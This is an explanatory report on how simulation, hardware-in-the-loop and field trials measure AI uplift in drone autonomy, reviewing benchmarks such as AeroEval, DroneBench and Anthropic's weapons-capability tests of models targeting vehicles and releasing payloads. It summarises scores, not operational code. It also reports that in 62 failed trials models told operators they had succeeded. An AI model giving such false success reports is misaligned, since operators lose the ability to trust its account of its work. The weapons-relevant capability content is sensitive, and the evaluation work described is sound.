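# Simulation, hardware-in-the-loop and field trials as evidence of AI uplift in drone autonomy

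## What uplift means and where it can be tested

AI models can now write software that flies drones, and governments, AI developers and outside evaluators want to know how much this adds to what people could already do. For example, does access to an AI model let a non-expert make a drone find and follow a marked object? A search and rescue team could use such a drone, and so could someone who wants to track a person unlawfully. For this reason, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests how AI models cope with practical tasks, used a locate-and-follow task in their *Project Pilot* evaluation. The answer depends on who or what the evaluator compares, and on whether the drone flies in simulation, in a hall or over a field.

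### Model, person and world

People often confuse three things: what a model does alone, how people perform with it compared with people without it, and what then changes in the world.

An evaluator can measure a model's autonomous capability by giving it a computer, a link to the drone and an instruction, then counting how often the drone finds and follows the object without anyone helping. Drone-Bench, the set of scored tasks in *Project Pilot*, measures this capability. Its pass mark comes from people who worked with AI coding agents, so it includes no group working without AI.

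Uplift is the difference AI access makes to what a person or team achieves, measured against a comparable control group without it. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), for example, is an uplift study that compared teams with and without AI on a real robot. Such studies assign participants at random to make the groups comparable. If volunteers chose their own group, the keener programmers might all choose the AI, and the study would measure their keenness along with the AI's help.

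A model's autonomy score does not determine how much uplift it gives, because either can be high while the other is low. A model might write excellent flight software but fail alone because it cannot change a flat battery. A person working with it can change the battery in seconds, so the uplift is large even though the model's autonomous capability is nil. Or a model might complete the task every time on its own, yet give no uplift to an experienced drone engineer who already had working software. Anthropic remarks that "uplift often precedes autonomy", and *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) later gave most of the same robot tasks to a model working alone. However, this is a pattern one company has seen in a few domains.

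Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three conditions for an uplift experiment: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. People working alone keep web search, documentation and their other usual tools, because removing them would inflate the measured uplift. This baseline is demanding for drones, since a beginner can start from free flight software and published algorithms. The hard part, as Anthropic and Andon Labs say of their own task, is choosing among existing solutions, adapting them and chaining them together.

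Vaccaro and colleagues' main measure is the ratio U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people with AI and H that of people alone. A second ratio, S = HAI / max(H, AI), compares people with AI to the better of people alone and AI alone. In an invented example, non-experts get the drone to follow the object in 20% of attempts, non-experts with AI in 60%, and the model alone in 50%. U is then 3, because access to AI triples the success rate, and S is 1.2, because non-experts with AI do only a little better than the model alone.

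Ratios can mislead, especially in small trials. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% both give U = 5, though the second is a far bigger change. When nobody in the control group succeeds, H is zero and U becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. With few participants, this can happen by chance. If non-experts have a true success rate of 20%, four of them making one attempt each will all fail in about 41% of trials (0.8 to the fourth power). It seems safer to report each group's raw success rate next to any ratio.

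Organisations also define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) has used the word for help to people with harmful aims, and OpenAI has applied it to changes from one model version to the next, which involve no human participants. The word suggests an improvement, but a trial can also find no effect or a harmful one. The control group must also work without AI, which requires supervision when participants have chatbots on their phones.

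*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls uplift ill defined and therefore hard to measure, and recommends scoring success at several points along the task. A find-and-follow trial could record whether the participant connected to the drone, whether the software picked out the right object, how long the drone kept the object in view, and whether it found the object again after losing it. A single pass-or-fail score would lose most of this information.

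Whether AI changes real-world outcomes is a separate question. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pictures each actor on a ladder. The actor starts with some rungs (money, skill, equipment, access), AI may add others, and the missing ones still separate the actor from the outcome. In the paper's biology example, one study found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025 found no significant effect on completing the multistage work itself. That result doesn't rule out a small effect, and those models are now old, but a large gain in writing the protocol does not guarantee a gain in the laboratory.

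Drones present fewer physical barriers than virology because anyone can buy one. But a beginner with good tracking software still needs an aircraft that can run it and somewhere to fly, and a professional team may have had equivalent software for years. Following a marked object is also a stand-in for the uses that worry evaluators, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that performance on stand-in tasks does not always predict performance on real ones.

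### From a written question to an outdoor flight

Most drone tests involve an autopilot, the firmware that stabilises a drone and carries out its flight commands. PX4, ArduPilot and Betaflight are open-source examples. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025) likens the autopilot to the part of the human brain that keeps the lungs breathing at night. Code that an AI model writes for a find-and-follow task normally sits above the autopilot. It sets where the drone should go, and the autopilot calculates what each motor must do.

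A text-only benchmark tests a model's choices without connecting it to an autopilot. In *UAVBench*, Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2025) generated 50,000 multiple-choice questions about drone missions and evaluated 32 models. In one question, a fixed-wing drone is searching near an airport with a 30% battery reserve, in a crosswind that strengthens with altitude, and the model must choose among seven actions. The whole situation, including altitude and battery level, is only described in text. In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026) point out that the benchmark has no noisy or failing sensors and that nothing happens after the model answers. By their calculation, the best model in the original evaluation correctly answered 83.55% of a validated set of 2,000 questions. Always answering C would have scored 25.3%.

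Michelson and colleagues also ran small models on a circuit board intended for robots. One model answered 80 of 100 questions correctly on both the board and a desktop machine, but its median time per question was about 17 seconds on the board and one second on the desktop. Although the board is real hardware, the experiment still belongs with the text-only benchmarks because the model only answered questions and the board ran no autopilot or flight code.

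Software-in-the-loop simulation (SITL) runs the real autopilot code on an ordinary computer, while a simulator supplies the aircraft, its sensors and the world around it. According to the PX4 documentation page *Simulation*, the simulator sends PX4 artificial readings from motion sensors and satellite positioning, PX4 returns motor values, and the simulator applies those values to the modelled aircraft. Other programs can command this aircraft much as they would a real one, so SITL is convenient for trying out AI-written code. Simulator and autopilot advance in lockstep, so a tester can run a flight faster than real time, or pause it and step through the code.

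Gazebo and AirSim simulate the vehicle and the world, while PX4 SITL, which drone papers often list alongside them, is the autopilot code that flies in them. Testers therefore usually run PX4 SITL together with one of the other two. PX4's core developers support Gazebo themselves, and a single command can start both programs. AirSim, which PX4's *AirSim Simulation* lists as community supported, uses the Unreal game engine and also works with PX4. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "tested in Gazebo" which autopilot, if any, was flying.

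In hardware-in-the-loop testing (HIL), the code runs on real drone electronics while some of the sensor data are simulated. Usually the flight controller, the circuit board that runs the autopilot, sits on a bench and receives simulated readings. According to PX4's *Hardware Simulation*, this runs more of the flight code than SITL does and exposes faults that a desktop computer can hide. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists realistic communication delays, sensor noise and motor behaviour as further advantages. Realistic motor behaviour depends on the rig, because PX4's own HIL mode blocks the motors. HIL also includes flying a real drone that receives simulated camera images.

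Indoor flight tests replace the simulator with a real aircraft flying in real air, using its own motors and sensors. Only the room is artificial. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a test space at Harbin Institute of Technology, 7 metres by 7 and 4 metres high, where 16 cameras track the drone's movement. Nets and tethers can limit damage from a crash. Such a room has no weather, and if the cameras send their measurements to the drone, its position data is probably more accurate than it would ever be outside.

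A field trial is an outdoor flight in which nothing is simulated, including the sensors, weather and radio conditions. Wind, obstacles and passers-by vary between flights, so two attempts with identical code are never quite the same test. Field trials range from a flight over an empty field on a calm morning, with an orange marker on the grass, to the pursuit of a moving object among trees in gusty wind.

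### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how the same software performs in simulation and in reality. It exists because a simulator contains only what its makers put into it. If the simulated camera never blurs and the simulated radio link never drops out, software that relies on either will look better than it is. A simulator can also make software look worse than it is. For example, it might draw the marked object so crudely that a detector trained on photographs misses it, even though the detector would have found the real object.

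The gap between simulation and real flight may affect the two groups in an uplift study differently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that participants with AI succeed in 80% of simulated flights and the control group in 40%. If real flight halves both rates, the ratio stays at 2 while the difference shrinks from 40 percentage points to 20. But participants with AI can try many versions quickly, and may end up with code fitted to the simulator's quirks. Both groups might then succeed in 30% of real flights, which would mean no uplift. Or the control group's code might be more fragile, in which case the simulation understated the uplift. Measuring the gap for one piece of software does not show which of these has happened.

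### Six claims an evaluator may want to make

Evaluators want to draw conclusions of quite different kinds from these tests. The conclusions do not form a staircase, with each one implying those below it. AI access can help people with a task that the model cannot finish alone, and a model can fly the whole task in a test hall without adding anything for people who could already do it. For the find-and-follow task, the six claims are these:

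1. Model A beats model B. Its answers or its code score higher on the same test, which ranks the two models and leaves open whether either is any good.

2. A model can do one component. It can pick the marked object out of a video, for example, whatever happens in navigation or flight.

3. Its code runs on real electronics. The program fits on the hardware the drone will use and keeps up with the data coming in, where a desktop computer might have had power to spare.

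4. The whole task works in real flight. The drone takes off, finds the object and follows it, with every component running at once and each one inheriting the errors of the one before.

5. AI access helps people. Non-experts with the model do better than comparable non-experts without it. This is the uplift claim, and it makes no sense without a control group.

6. The result would hold under operational conditions, meaning unfamiliar places, bad weather, crowds, fast-moving objects and users under pressure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to state for which people, tasks, settings and AI systems they expect a finding to hold. Anthropic and Andon Labs, whose drone flew slowly in a single office, write that judging operational capability would take more realistic and more diverse experiments than theirs.

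## AI-written drone missions in Gazebo and AirSim

Most tests of language models as drone controllers are run only in simulation. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, surveyed 22 earlier systems in which a language model commands a drone. They counted 59 uses of a model family across these systems, only 9 of which involved a real aircraft. Much of the evidence about what AI adds to drone autonomy therefore comes from simulation. The strength of that evidence depends on what the simulator calculates and how the testers decide whether a mission has succeeded.

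### One cycle of a simulated flight

During a SITL flight, the simulator and the autopilot repeat a short cycle, typically hundreds of times per simulated second:

1. The simulator takes the latest motor commands and works out the forces on the aircraft, which are the thrust of each propeller, gravity and air drag. From these it calculates how far the aircraft moves and turns during one small step of time.

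2. It converts the new position and motion into the readings that real sensors would give, usually with some random noise added.

3. The autopilot uses the readings to estimate where the aircraft is and how it is tilted, compares this with where it should be, and returns a new command for each motor.

4. The simulator's clock advances by one step, and the cycle starts again.

For example, if a 1 kg drone is hovering and the autopilot raises the total thrust from 9.8 to 10.8 newtons, the extra newton accelerates the drone upwards at 1 metre per second squared. If each step lasts 4 milliseconds, the drone gains 0.004 metres per second in one step and 1 metre per second after 250 steps, ignoring drag. The simulated sensors register the climb, and the autopilot reduces the thrust as the drone nears its target height.

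An AI-written program is not part of this cycle. The simulator and the autopilot can wait for each other, but neither normally waits for a language model. This doesn't matter if the model wrote the whole program before take-off, but it does if the model chooses each move during the flight. In a simulation running at five times real speed, a model that takes 3 seconds to choose a move leaves the drone hovering for 15 simulated seconds.

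### How the two simulators differ

Gazebo is a general robot simulator that handles wheeled robots and robot arms as well as aircraft, and users can choose its physics engine. AirSim, which began at Microsoft, has its own simpler flight physics. The choice of physics probably matters little for slow flight between waypoints in still air. In either simulator, results in strong wind or close to the ground depend on which effects the tester has modelled.

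The simulators differ more clearly in their camera images. *Large Language Models to Enhance Multi-task Drone Operations in Simulated Environments* (2026) describes the combination of PX4 and Gazebo as "comparatively rudimentary" beside AirSim and unable to reproduce realistic scenes well. The paper gives no measurements to support this judgement, but AirSim's Unreal engine does draw more lifelike scenes. The added realism matters for a task like recognising a person in a high-visibility vest, but hardly at all for flying in a square.

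The speed of both simulators depends on the computer, the scenery and the number of cameras. Gazebo can run a plain world without drawing anything on a screen, which suits large batches of flights. AirSim's detailed scenes need a capable graphics card. Hundreds of waypoint flights without images would therefore usually need less computing power in Gazebo.

The Open Source Robotics Foundation still develops Gazebo, but the name may refer to quite different programs in different papers. Support for the original, now known as Gazebo Classic, ended in January 2025. Its successor has had several releases, including Fortress from 2021, whose support was due to end in September 2026. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would stop updating the original AirSim. Other developers continued the code as Colosseum, and researchers were still publishing AirSim results in 2026. An unmaintained simulator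 can give good results, but they become harder to repeat if it stops working with newer autopilot versions.

### Following 293 programs through AeroEval

*AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) measures how often AI-written programs complete their missions in Gazebo and AirSim. A user describes a mission in ordinary language and a model writes a Python program for it. AeroEval then checks the program and, if it fails, sends the model a diagnosis so it can try again. In *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025), Burke did this by hand, pasting each error message back into the model.

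Before any simulated flight, the first set of checks tests whether the Python is valid, whether the drone commands exist, and whether the program includes every phase of the mission, such as the return to the depot. If the program passes, it runs in simulation, and a second set of checks examines the drone's path.

In AirSim, the researchers used 20 navigation tasks, such as flying through waypoints or tracing a shape while facing a given direction. CLG, an earlier system that already returned simulator results to the model, completed 11. With AeroEval's checks added, it completed 19, gaining nine tasks and losing one that it had completed on its own. The scoring was strict but easy to reproduce. The flight had to have the same number of waypoints as a reference path, each within 2 metres of its counterpart, so a drone that made a harmless extra stop would fail.

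In Gazebo, a drone running PX4 attempted five longer missions: delivering to several addresses, surveying a farm, inspecting a cable, inspecting a radio tower, and finding and following a person. Each mission had ten runs, and the model could write up to 15 programs per run. The experiment can't be used to compare the simulators' difficulty, because the navigation tasks ran only in AirSim and the longer missions only in Gazebo.

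The main experiment used o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, and the table shows its results. The first column comes from separate runs in which the model had only one attempt to write a program. The other columns come from runs with AeroEval's checks. The code-check figures for each mission combine programs that passed everything with those that passed the code checks but failed in flight.

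| Mission | Successful runs, one program only | Successful runs with AeroEval | Programs written | Passed code checks | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 60 | 25 | 13 |
| Farm survey | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 75 | 36 | 9 |
| Cable inspection | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Radio-tower inspection | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 128 | 70 | 6 |
| Search and follow | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 19 | 10 | 10 |
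| Total | 17 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 293 | 151 | 48 |

Astu and colleagues therefore report success in 88% of runs, although only 16% of the programs passed. The 88% is the success rate for a user who can wait while the model tries again, while the 16% is the chance that a program picked at random from all those generated passes. The 16% is weighted towards the hardest mission, radio-tower inspection, which needed so many attempts that it produced 128 of the 293 programs.

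The paper gives the number of programs that passed everything as 48 in most places and 44 in one. One would expect 44, because there were 44 successful runs and a run should stop as soon as one program passes. The four extra programs are in the delivery mission, with 13 passes in 10 runs, and the farm survey, with 9 passes in 8 successful runs. It is unclear where they came from, but using 44 instead of 48 only lowers the pass rate from 16% to 15%.

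Of the 151 programs that passed the code checks, 103 failed in simulated flight. All 103 were for deliveries, farm surveys or tower inspections, where success depends on the layout of the simulated world. In the tower inspection, only 6 of the 70 programs that passed the code checks also passed in flight. In the cable and search missions, every program that passed the code checks also passed in flight.

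A separate experiment, with the flight checks switched off, shows what the code checks missed. The model could rewrite each program up to three times. Delivery drones flew straight into a building in 8 of 10 runs. All ten farm surveys began at the wrong edge of the field, and all ten tower inspections flew at the wrong height or left gaps between their search lanes. A straight line between two addresses looks fine in code and is wrong only because a building stands in the way. Starting at the wrong edge is a much milder fault, which a farmer might not notice, but both count as failures.

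Runs succeeded 56% of the time with flight checks alone, 44% with code checks alone and 88% with both. Without the code checks, 4 of 10 search programs used drone commands incorrectly.

### When another AI model marks the flight

AeroEval uses a language model to judge its five longer missions because a task such as a farm survey has many acceptable paths, unlike a navigation task, which ordinary software can score because it has one correct path. The model receives a list of the drone's positions, headings and hovering times, along with a written description of the buildings and other obstacles, and must determine from this text whether the drone kept clear of them. No separate geometry software checks its answer, even though a computer can easily calculate whether a recorded position lies inside a building.

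Human experts labelled 15 of the flights, 12 as bad and 3 as good. The AI judge accepted all 3 good flights, but it also accepted 3 of the 12 bad ones. With so few cases, the true rate of wrong acceptance could be from about 9% to 53% (a 95% interval). When the researchers ran the judge three times on each flight, it gave the same verdict every time for 14 of the 15, so its mistakes were mostly stable and rerunning it would not have removed them.

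If the judge wrongly accepts 25% of bad flights, and the 103 it rejected were all bad, then about 34 of the 48 accepted programs also flew badly. At a 9% error rate, the number would be about 10. These figures are rough, since the 15 labelled flights may not be typical. The tower inspections suggest a lower error rate for at least one mission, because the judge rejected 64 flights there and accepted only 6. The 88% is the share of runs that satisfied AeroEval's own checks, and an expert would probably call a smaller share successful.

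AeroEval also conflicts with *AeroGen* (Astu and Simmhan, 2026) on how often first attempts succeed. AeroEval tests the generator from AeroGen, an earlier system by two of the same researchers. *AeroGen* reports first-attempt success in 64% of runs with o3-mini and 92% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, while AeroEval reports 34% and 42% for the same generator and models. With 25 runs per model in one study and 50 in the other, chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

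The two studies used different methods. AeroGen lists the search mission only as an outdoor flight, while AeroEval ran it in Gazebo. AeroGen also scored deliveries and farm surveys by comparing the flight with an expected path, allowing an error of 0.2 metres, but AeroEval used the AI judge. It isn't clear which differences produced the gap. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, AeroEval's checks raised success to 94%, which looks like a much bigger benefit from a base of 42% than from one of 92%.

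AeroGen shows more about what the model needs to be told. Given only a request for a program, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 35% of the navigation tasks and none of the five longer missions. Given a detailed briefing as well, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each succeeded in all 25 runs. The briefing described the drone commands, flight rules, the drone's abilities, the available software and the surroundings, and it included example programs. With only the commands, rules and examples, the success rate on the longer missions was 8%. Removing just the examples from the full briefing made every mission fail.

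This briefing makes uplift harder to estimate, because people who know drones wrote it and a beginner with the same model would start without it. But the AeroGen tests allowed one attempt with no repairs, while an AI coding agent can look up documentation and correct its own errors. A beginner's real success rate could therefore be well above 0% and well below 100%.

### Three successful flights outdoors

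Astu and colleagues also flew three of the accepted missions on a DJI Ryze Tello, a small consumer drone, in an open field with a radius of about 50 metres. The missions were a delivery with no real package, a farm survey, and the search mission, in which the drone found and followed a person in a high-visibility vest. They flew each mission once, and all three succeeded without anyone having to intervene during the flight.

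Three successes in three flights are weak evidence of a high success rate. If each flight succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of three successes is p³, which is about 5% when p is 37%. The one-sided 95% lower bound on p is therefore 0.05^(1/3), or about 37%. Five successes in a row would raise the bound to 55%, and 29 in a row would raise it above 90%.

Even the 37% applies only to programs that had passed all of AeroEval's checks in simulation and that an expert had then reviewed before the flight. It is not a success rate for AI-written programs in general, most of which never got that far. The researchers also didn't fly any rejected programs, so nobody knows whether some that failed in simulation would have worked.

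The outdoor missions were also easier in some respects. The researchers shortened them because of the Tello's small battery. AeroGen's version of the delivery mission covered 600 metres at 2 metres per second in simulation, but 42 metres at 0.25 metres per second outdoors. An open field has little to collide with, and collision was the main fault in the simulated deliveries. The Tello also runs its maker's own flight software, while the simulated drone ran PX4. The flights therefore show that the mission programs could carry over to another drone, but not that PX4 behaves outdoors as it did in Gazebo.

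Retries make small counts even harder to interpret. Ramos Silva and Burke flew quadcopters in a netted outdoor cage and asked the model to choose a direction by rolling an imaginary die, move 1 metre that way and land. Models from five companies each completed the task on two aircraft, which the researchers summarise as ten out of ten. Those ten completions took 20 attempts, with up to four for a single combination of company and aircraft. Ten straight successes would give a lower bound of 74% on the success rate, but that bound doesn't apply here because the researchers retried failed attempts. They treat their real flights as demonstrations and calculate no success rate from them.

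### Valid commands and completed missions

A model can also command the drone step by step during the flight, without writing a program first. *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (Lim, Khor and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small open models, PX4 and Nvidia's Isaac Sim simulator. The drone had to find an object among obstacles and get within 0.5 metres of it in at most 20 steps. One model reported whether the object was in the camera image, and another chose the next turn or movement.

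Three of the four models that chose the movements, Gemma3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2, gave valid commands 100% of the time. Yet the best pairing of models completed 8 of its 20 missions (40%), and the other pairings with these three completed 30% or 35%. The fourth model, DeepSeek-LLM, gave valid commands 38% of the time and completed at most one of 20 missions with any partner.

The definition of "valid" helps explain the gap. A command was valid if it had the right format and its number fell within the permitted range, so "Turn 90 degrees right" passed even if the object was on the left. Some drones overshot the object or stopped short of it. The study also checked only that the camera model answered yes or no, not that the answer was correct, and wrong answers caused further failures.

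The models choosing the movements had 3 to 7 billion parameters, so the 40% figure doesn't show what larger models can do in 2026. The distinction between a valid command and a finished mission still matters for newer models, though. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026) tests ten of them in AirSim and Isaac Sim, where the drone had to reach its target and then declare that it had arrived. Open models with 9 billion parameters or fewer succeeded in under half of the episodes in which they reached the target, because they failed to declare arrival in the rest. The leading commercial models succeeded in over three quarters of such episodes.

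In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) gave six models control of ten simulated drones running ArduPilot. In one task, the models had to spread the drones over a rectangular area and could use a planning tool to calculate their positions. GPT-5.2 often got the drones into position but failed to land them all and switch off their motors, so it succeeded in only 20% of runs. Without the planning tool, its success rate rose to 100%.

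Success rose from 20% with the tool to 100% without it, but Iannoli and colleagues also changed the definition of success. Runs with the tool passed only if every drone reached its position and finished safely, while runs without it passed if at least one drone took off and landed inside the area and none collided. Iannoli and colleagues suggest that the model handled the tool badly, but the rise may owe more to the easier rule than to anything the model did.

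Definitions of success vary just as much between studies. AeroGen allowed an error of 0.2 metres on its fixed paths, Lim and colleagues allowed 0.5 metres from the object, and AeroEval allowed 2 metres at each waypoint. Ramos Silva and Burke counted a drone as having arrived if it came within 20 metres, so a flight that ended 10 metres from its destination would succeed by their definition but fail by the other three. Comparing these studies' headline percentages therefore makes little sense.

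Ramos Silva and Burke ran more than 1,000 simulated flights. In the main part of the study, they connected eleven models to ArduPilot and PX4 through ready-made commands and repeated each task five times per model on each autopilot. On six routine tasks, such as flying a square or returning to the launch point, eight models succeeded in at least 90% of trials with ArduPilot and seven did so with PX4. The choice of autopilot mattered most when the model had to upload a complete flight plan. Five models did this every time with ArduPilot. With PX4, three did it every time and three never did, even after the researchers repaired a fault in their own software.

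One of their tasks shows how a lenient scorer can hide a weakness. The model had to take the drone up to 20 metres, hold it there for about ten seconds and land. All 110 simulated trials passed because the scorer checked the height and the landing but not the hover time. The drone hovered for between 8 and 12 seconds in only 26 trials, and hover times ranged from about 1 second to about 27.

The models' own reports could not replace flight data. Across all 1,037 scored trials, which included other tasks and models, 123 failed, and in 62 of those the model reported success to the operator. The test software was partly responsible, since in 30 of the 62 the model was repeating a false success message from the researchers' server.

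Ramos Silva and Burke also wrote a conventional script, with no AI, that flew the same missions and passed all eight that it could run. In these tasks, the models therefore let a person request a flight in ordinary language but didn't make new kinds of flight possible. That may help a great deal if the person can't write such a script, but it helps little if they already can. The script shows what an expert can do without AI, but it can't replace a control group of beginners.

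## Simulation-only tests of AI flight software in 2026

The programs that Astu and colleagues tested told a drone where to fly, and the autopilot controlled the flight. Three other tests from 2026 were harder. Anthropic had models write software that reacts to camera images and unreliable sensors, the engineer Josh Holder had them build basic control software, and researchers at the South Korean company NAVER Cloud had them steer a drone one decision at a time. All three tests first appeared with only simulation results. Anthropic nevertheless treats its scores as a minimum for what a person with AI could achieve, which is a strong claim to base on simulated flights.

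### Twelve launches per trial

The September 2026 scores come from Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). To learn what models could contribute to weapons development, the company designed three flight-software tests for a simulated small quadcopter. One required the drone to reach a vehicle on a road, another required it to fly a route with unreliable GPS, and the third involved releasing a payload.

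The model started each trial with a written brief and a workspace containing basic Python libraries. The simulated drone ran real autopilot firmware, Betaflight, in a software-in-the-loop (SITL) setup with simulated wind, sensor noise and a camera. The model wrote a program and launched the drone. It then received the outcome, the flight path, a motion sensor log and images from the onboard camera, which is roughly what an engineer would collect after a test flight. The model could edit its program and launch again, up to a total of 12 launches, or 15 in the payload test.

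Conditions changed at random from launch to launch. In the vehicle test, for example, the drone's starting height, distance and direction varied, as did the vehicle's position on the road. A program that replayed the movements from an earlier success would therefore miss. Every model flew the same set of random variations, so no model had an easier set of launches than another.

The success rate in the vehicle test counts all 12 launches in each trial, including the early ones when the model was still finding its mistakes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 80% of launches in the easiest setting, or 48 of 60 across five trials. It would get this score if it failed only the first two launches in three of the trials and the first three in the other two. It would also get this score if its finished programs still failed one time in five. The first case is much more impressive, but the success rate is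 the same in both. The GPS test avoids this problem because the model has 12 flights for development, and Anthropic then scores the software on five further flights that the model has not seen.

### Scores from easy to hard

Anthropic made the vehicle test harder in three ways. The vehicle could be parked, driving or evading the drone, its colours could stand out or blend in, and the roadside could be open or cluttered. The table shows success rates for Anthropic's Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and two Mythos models, and for Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

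| Setting | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, highly visible vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Low-contrast vehicle | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All nine settings (540 launches) | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

The five models rank in the same order whether the vehicle is parked or moving, but the gaps between them change. Opus 5 leads Mythos Preview by 10 percentage points with the parked vehicle and by 27 with the moving one. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 differ clearly only in the easiest setting, because both almost always fail in the others. No model consistently solved the settings with camouflage, evasion or decoy vehicles, so these settings provide little evidence of which model is better.

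Opus 5's overall 20% depends heavily on which settings Anthropic chose to include. Of about 108 successes, 48 came from the parked, highly visible vehicle. If Anthropic had left out three settings in which no launch succeeded, the same software would have scored 30%. Quoting only the 80% can give a very different impression of the model from quoting only the 20%.

In the GPS test, the models' ranking changed when the signal was disturbed. With an undisturbed signal, every model except Sonnet 5 flew the route and typically stopped within a metre or two of the destination. Sonnet 5 could not fly it reliably in the wind. When the signal dropped out several times, including on the final approach, Opus 5 typically finished 15 to 20 metres away and got within 5 metres on about a third of its flights. The two Mythos models finished slightly under 30 metres away. Kimi K3, which had kept up with the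 leaders until then, finished well over 100 metres away, as did Sonnet 5. Testing only with an undisturbed signal would have missed how far Kimi K3 fell behind the leaders when the signal dropped out. No model succeeded in the hardest setting, a long route with repeated false signals.

The smaller gaps in the table could be due to chance. The 60 launches in each setting come from only five trials, and launches in the same trial share most of their code, so a program with a serious fault may fail many times in a row. A standard correction divides the number of launches by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of launches per trial and ρ is the correlation between launches in the same trial. Anthropic gives no value for ρ, but if it were 0.5, the 60 launches would carry as much information as about nine independent ones (60 / 6.5). The gap between 80% and 5% would still be convincing, but the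 gap between 80% and 70% could easily be due to chance, even if all 60 launches were independent.

Working habits may explain part of Opus 5's lead. Anthropic found that Opus 5 changed about 9% of its lines of code between launches, while Mythos Preview changed about 25%. Only Opus 5 wrote a small physics model of the drone, which let it test code without using up a launch.

Anthropic publishes no score for a human engineer working under the same conditions or for a reference program, so it is unclear whether the hardest settings are difficult or impossible with the simulated camera. Ramos Silva and Burke flew a conventional script, which showed that most of their simulated tasks were possible.

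### Two generations of Claude on DroneBench

Anthropic also presents its results as evidence of a trajectory, but the flight scores are weak evidence of one because they come from five recent models and no older ones. In the vehicle test, the earlier Mythos Preview scored higher than Mythos 5.

Josh Holder, who works on aerospace autonomy, did compare model generations. His DroneBench (March 2026), which has no connection with Andon Labs' Drone-Bench, consists of four separate tasks:

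| Task | What the model had to produce | Attempts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| System identification | Software that brings an unknown system to any chosen target value | 15 | 7.5 minutes |
| Estimation | Software that works out a drone's position and velocity from infrequent sensor readings | 15 | 7.5 minutes |
| End-to-end control | Software that moves a drone from one position to another | 25 | 10 minutes |
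| Fine-tuning | A vision model trained to read a direction of travel from an arrow in an image | 30 | 3 hours |

The models worked in a sandbox where they could write a file, run Python and submit a solution. They were given the general requirements but not the scoring code. Some requirements went beyond a single flight under ideal conditions. In the control task, for example, the drone had to end within 0.1 metres of three targets, and Holder also required the software to handle a drone mass up to 10% higher or lower than expected.

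According to Holder, Claude went from 20% to 60% capable on these tasks in three months, from the 4.5 generation to the 4.6 generation. In the estimation task, the older models knew most of the relevant concepts but often made one or two crucial coding mistakes and didn't find them. The newer models worked more systematically. Opus 4.6 earned full credit on the fine-tuning task, although Holder ran that task only once per model because of its cost.

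That is a large improvement, but two generations are too few to show how long it will continue. Holder wrote that he would not be surprised if Claude 5 did extremely well on all four tasks. Opus 5's results in Anthropic's tests don't show whether it would, since the tasks and scoring were different.

Holder calls DroneBench "in some sense the easiest possible version" of such a benchmark. He supplied clear arrows, a function that generated training images, and a pretrained vision model to start from. The tasks were also separate, so no model had to make its own position estimates work with its own controller. He thought it unlikely that a Claude model of the time could design a drone controller end to end. He asked for harder tests on real hardware because it was still unclear how large the sim-to-real gap was.

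Holder also solved all four tasks himself, and most took him about an hour or two. He would have expected a pass rate nearer 80%, based on trends published by METR, an organisation that relates models' success to how long tasks take people. He suggests the rate was lower because models have seen less drone-control code than other software, since much of it is in restricted company repositories. The time limits may also have contributed, because the model had 10 minutes or less for three of the tasks, far less than Holder needed, though models write code much faster than people do. Other researchers can't easily check either explanation because he keeps the benchmark's code private, partly to stop developers from tuning models to it.

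### Ninety percent reached, 35% credited

In DroneCATS, the benchmark in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, the model chooses a drone's actions but doesn't write any software. At each step the model receives the current camera image and a list of its last five actions. It can fly towards a point in the image, turn, pause to think, or declare that it has arrived. A fixed program converts the choice into a flight command. The main episodes ran in AirSim with AirSim's own flight controller, so they didn't test firmware from a real drone.

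The first version of the study, posted on 1 September 2026, tested nine models in 80 episodes each. The target was either still or moving, and either visible or out of view at the start. An episode succeeded if the model declared arrival at least once while the drone was within 5 metres of the target and the target was in view.

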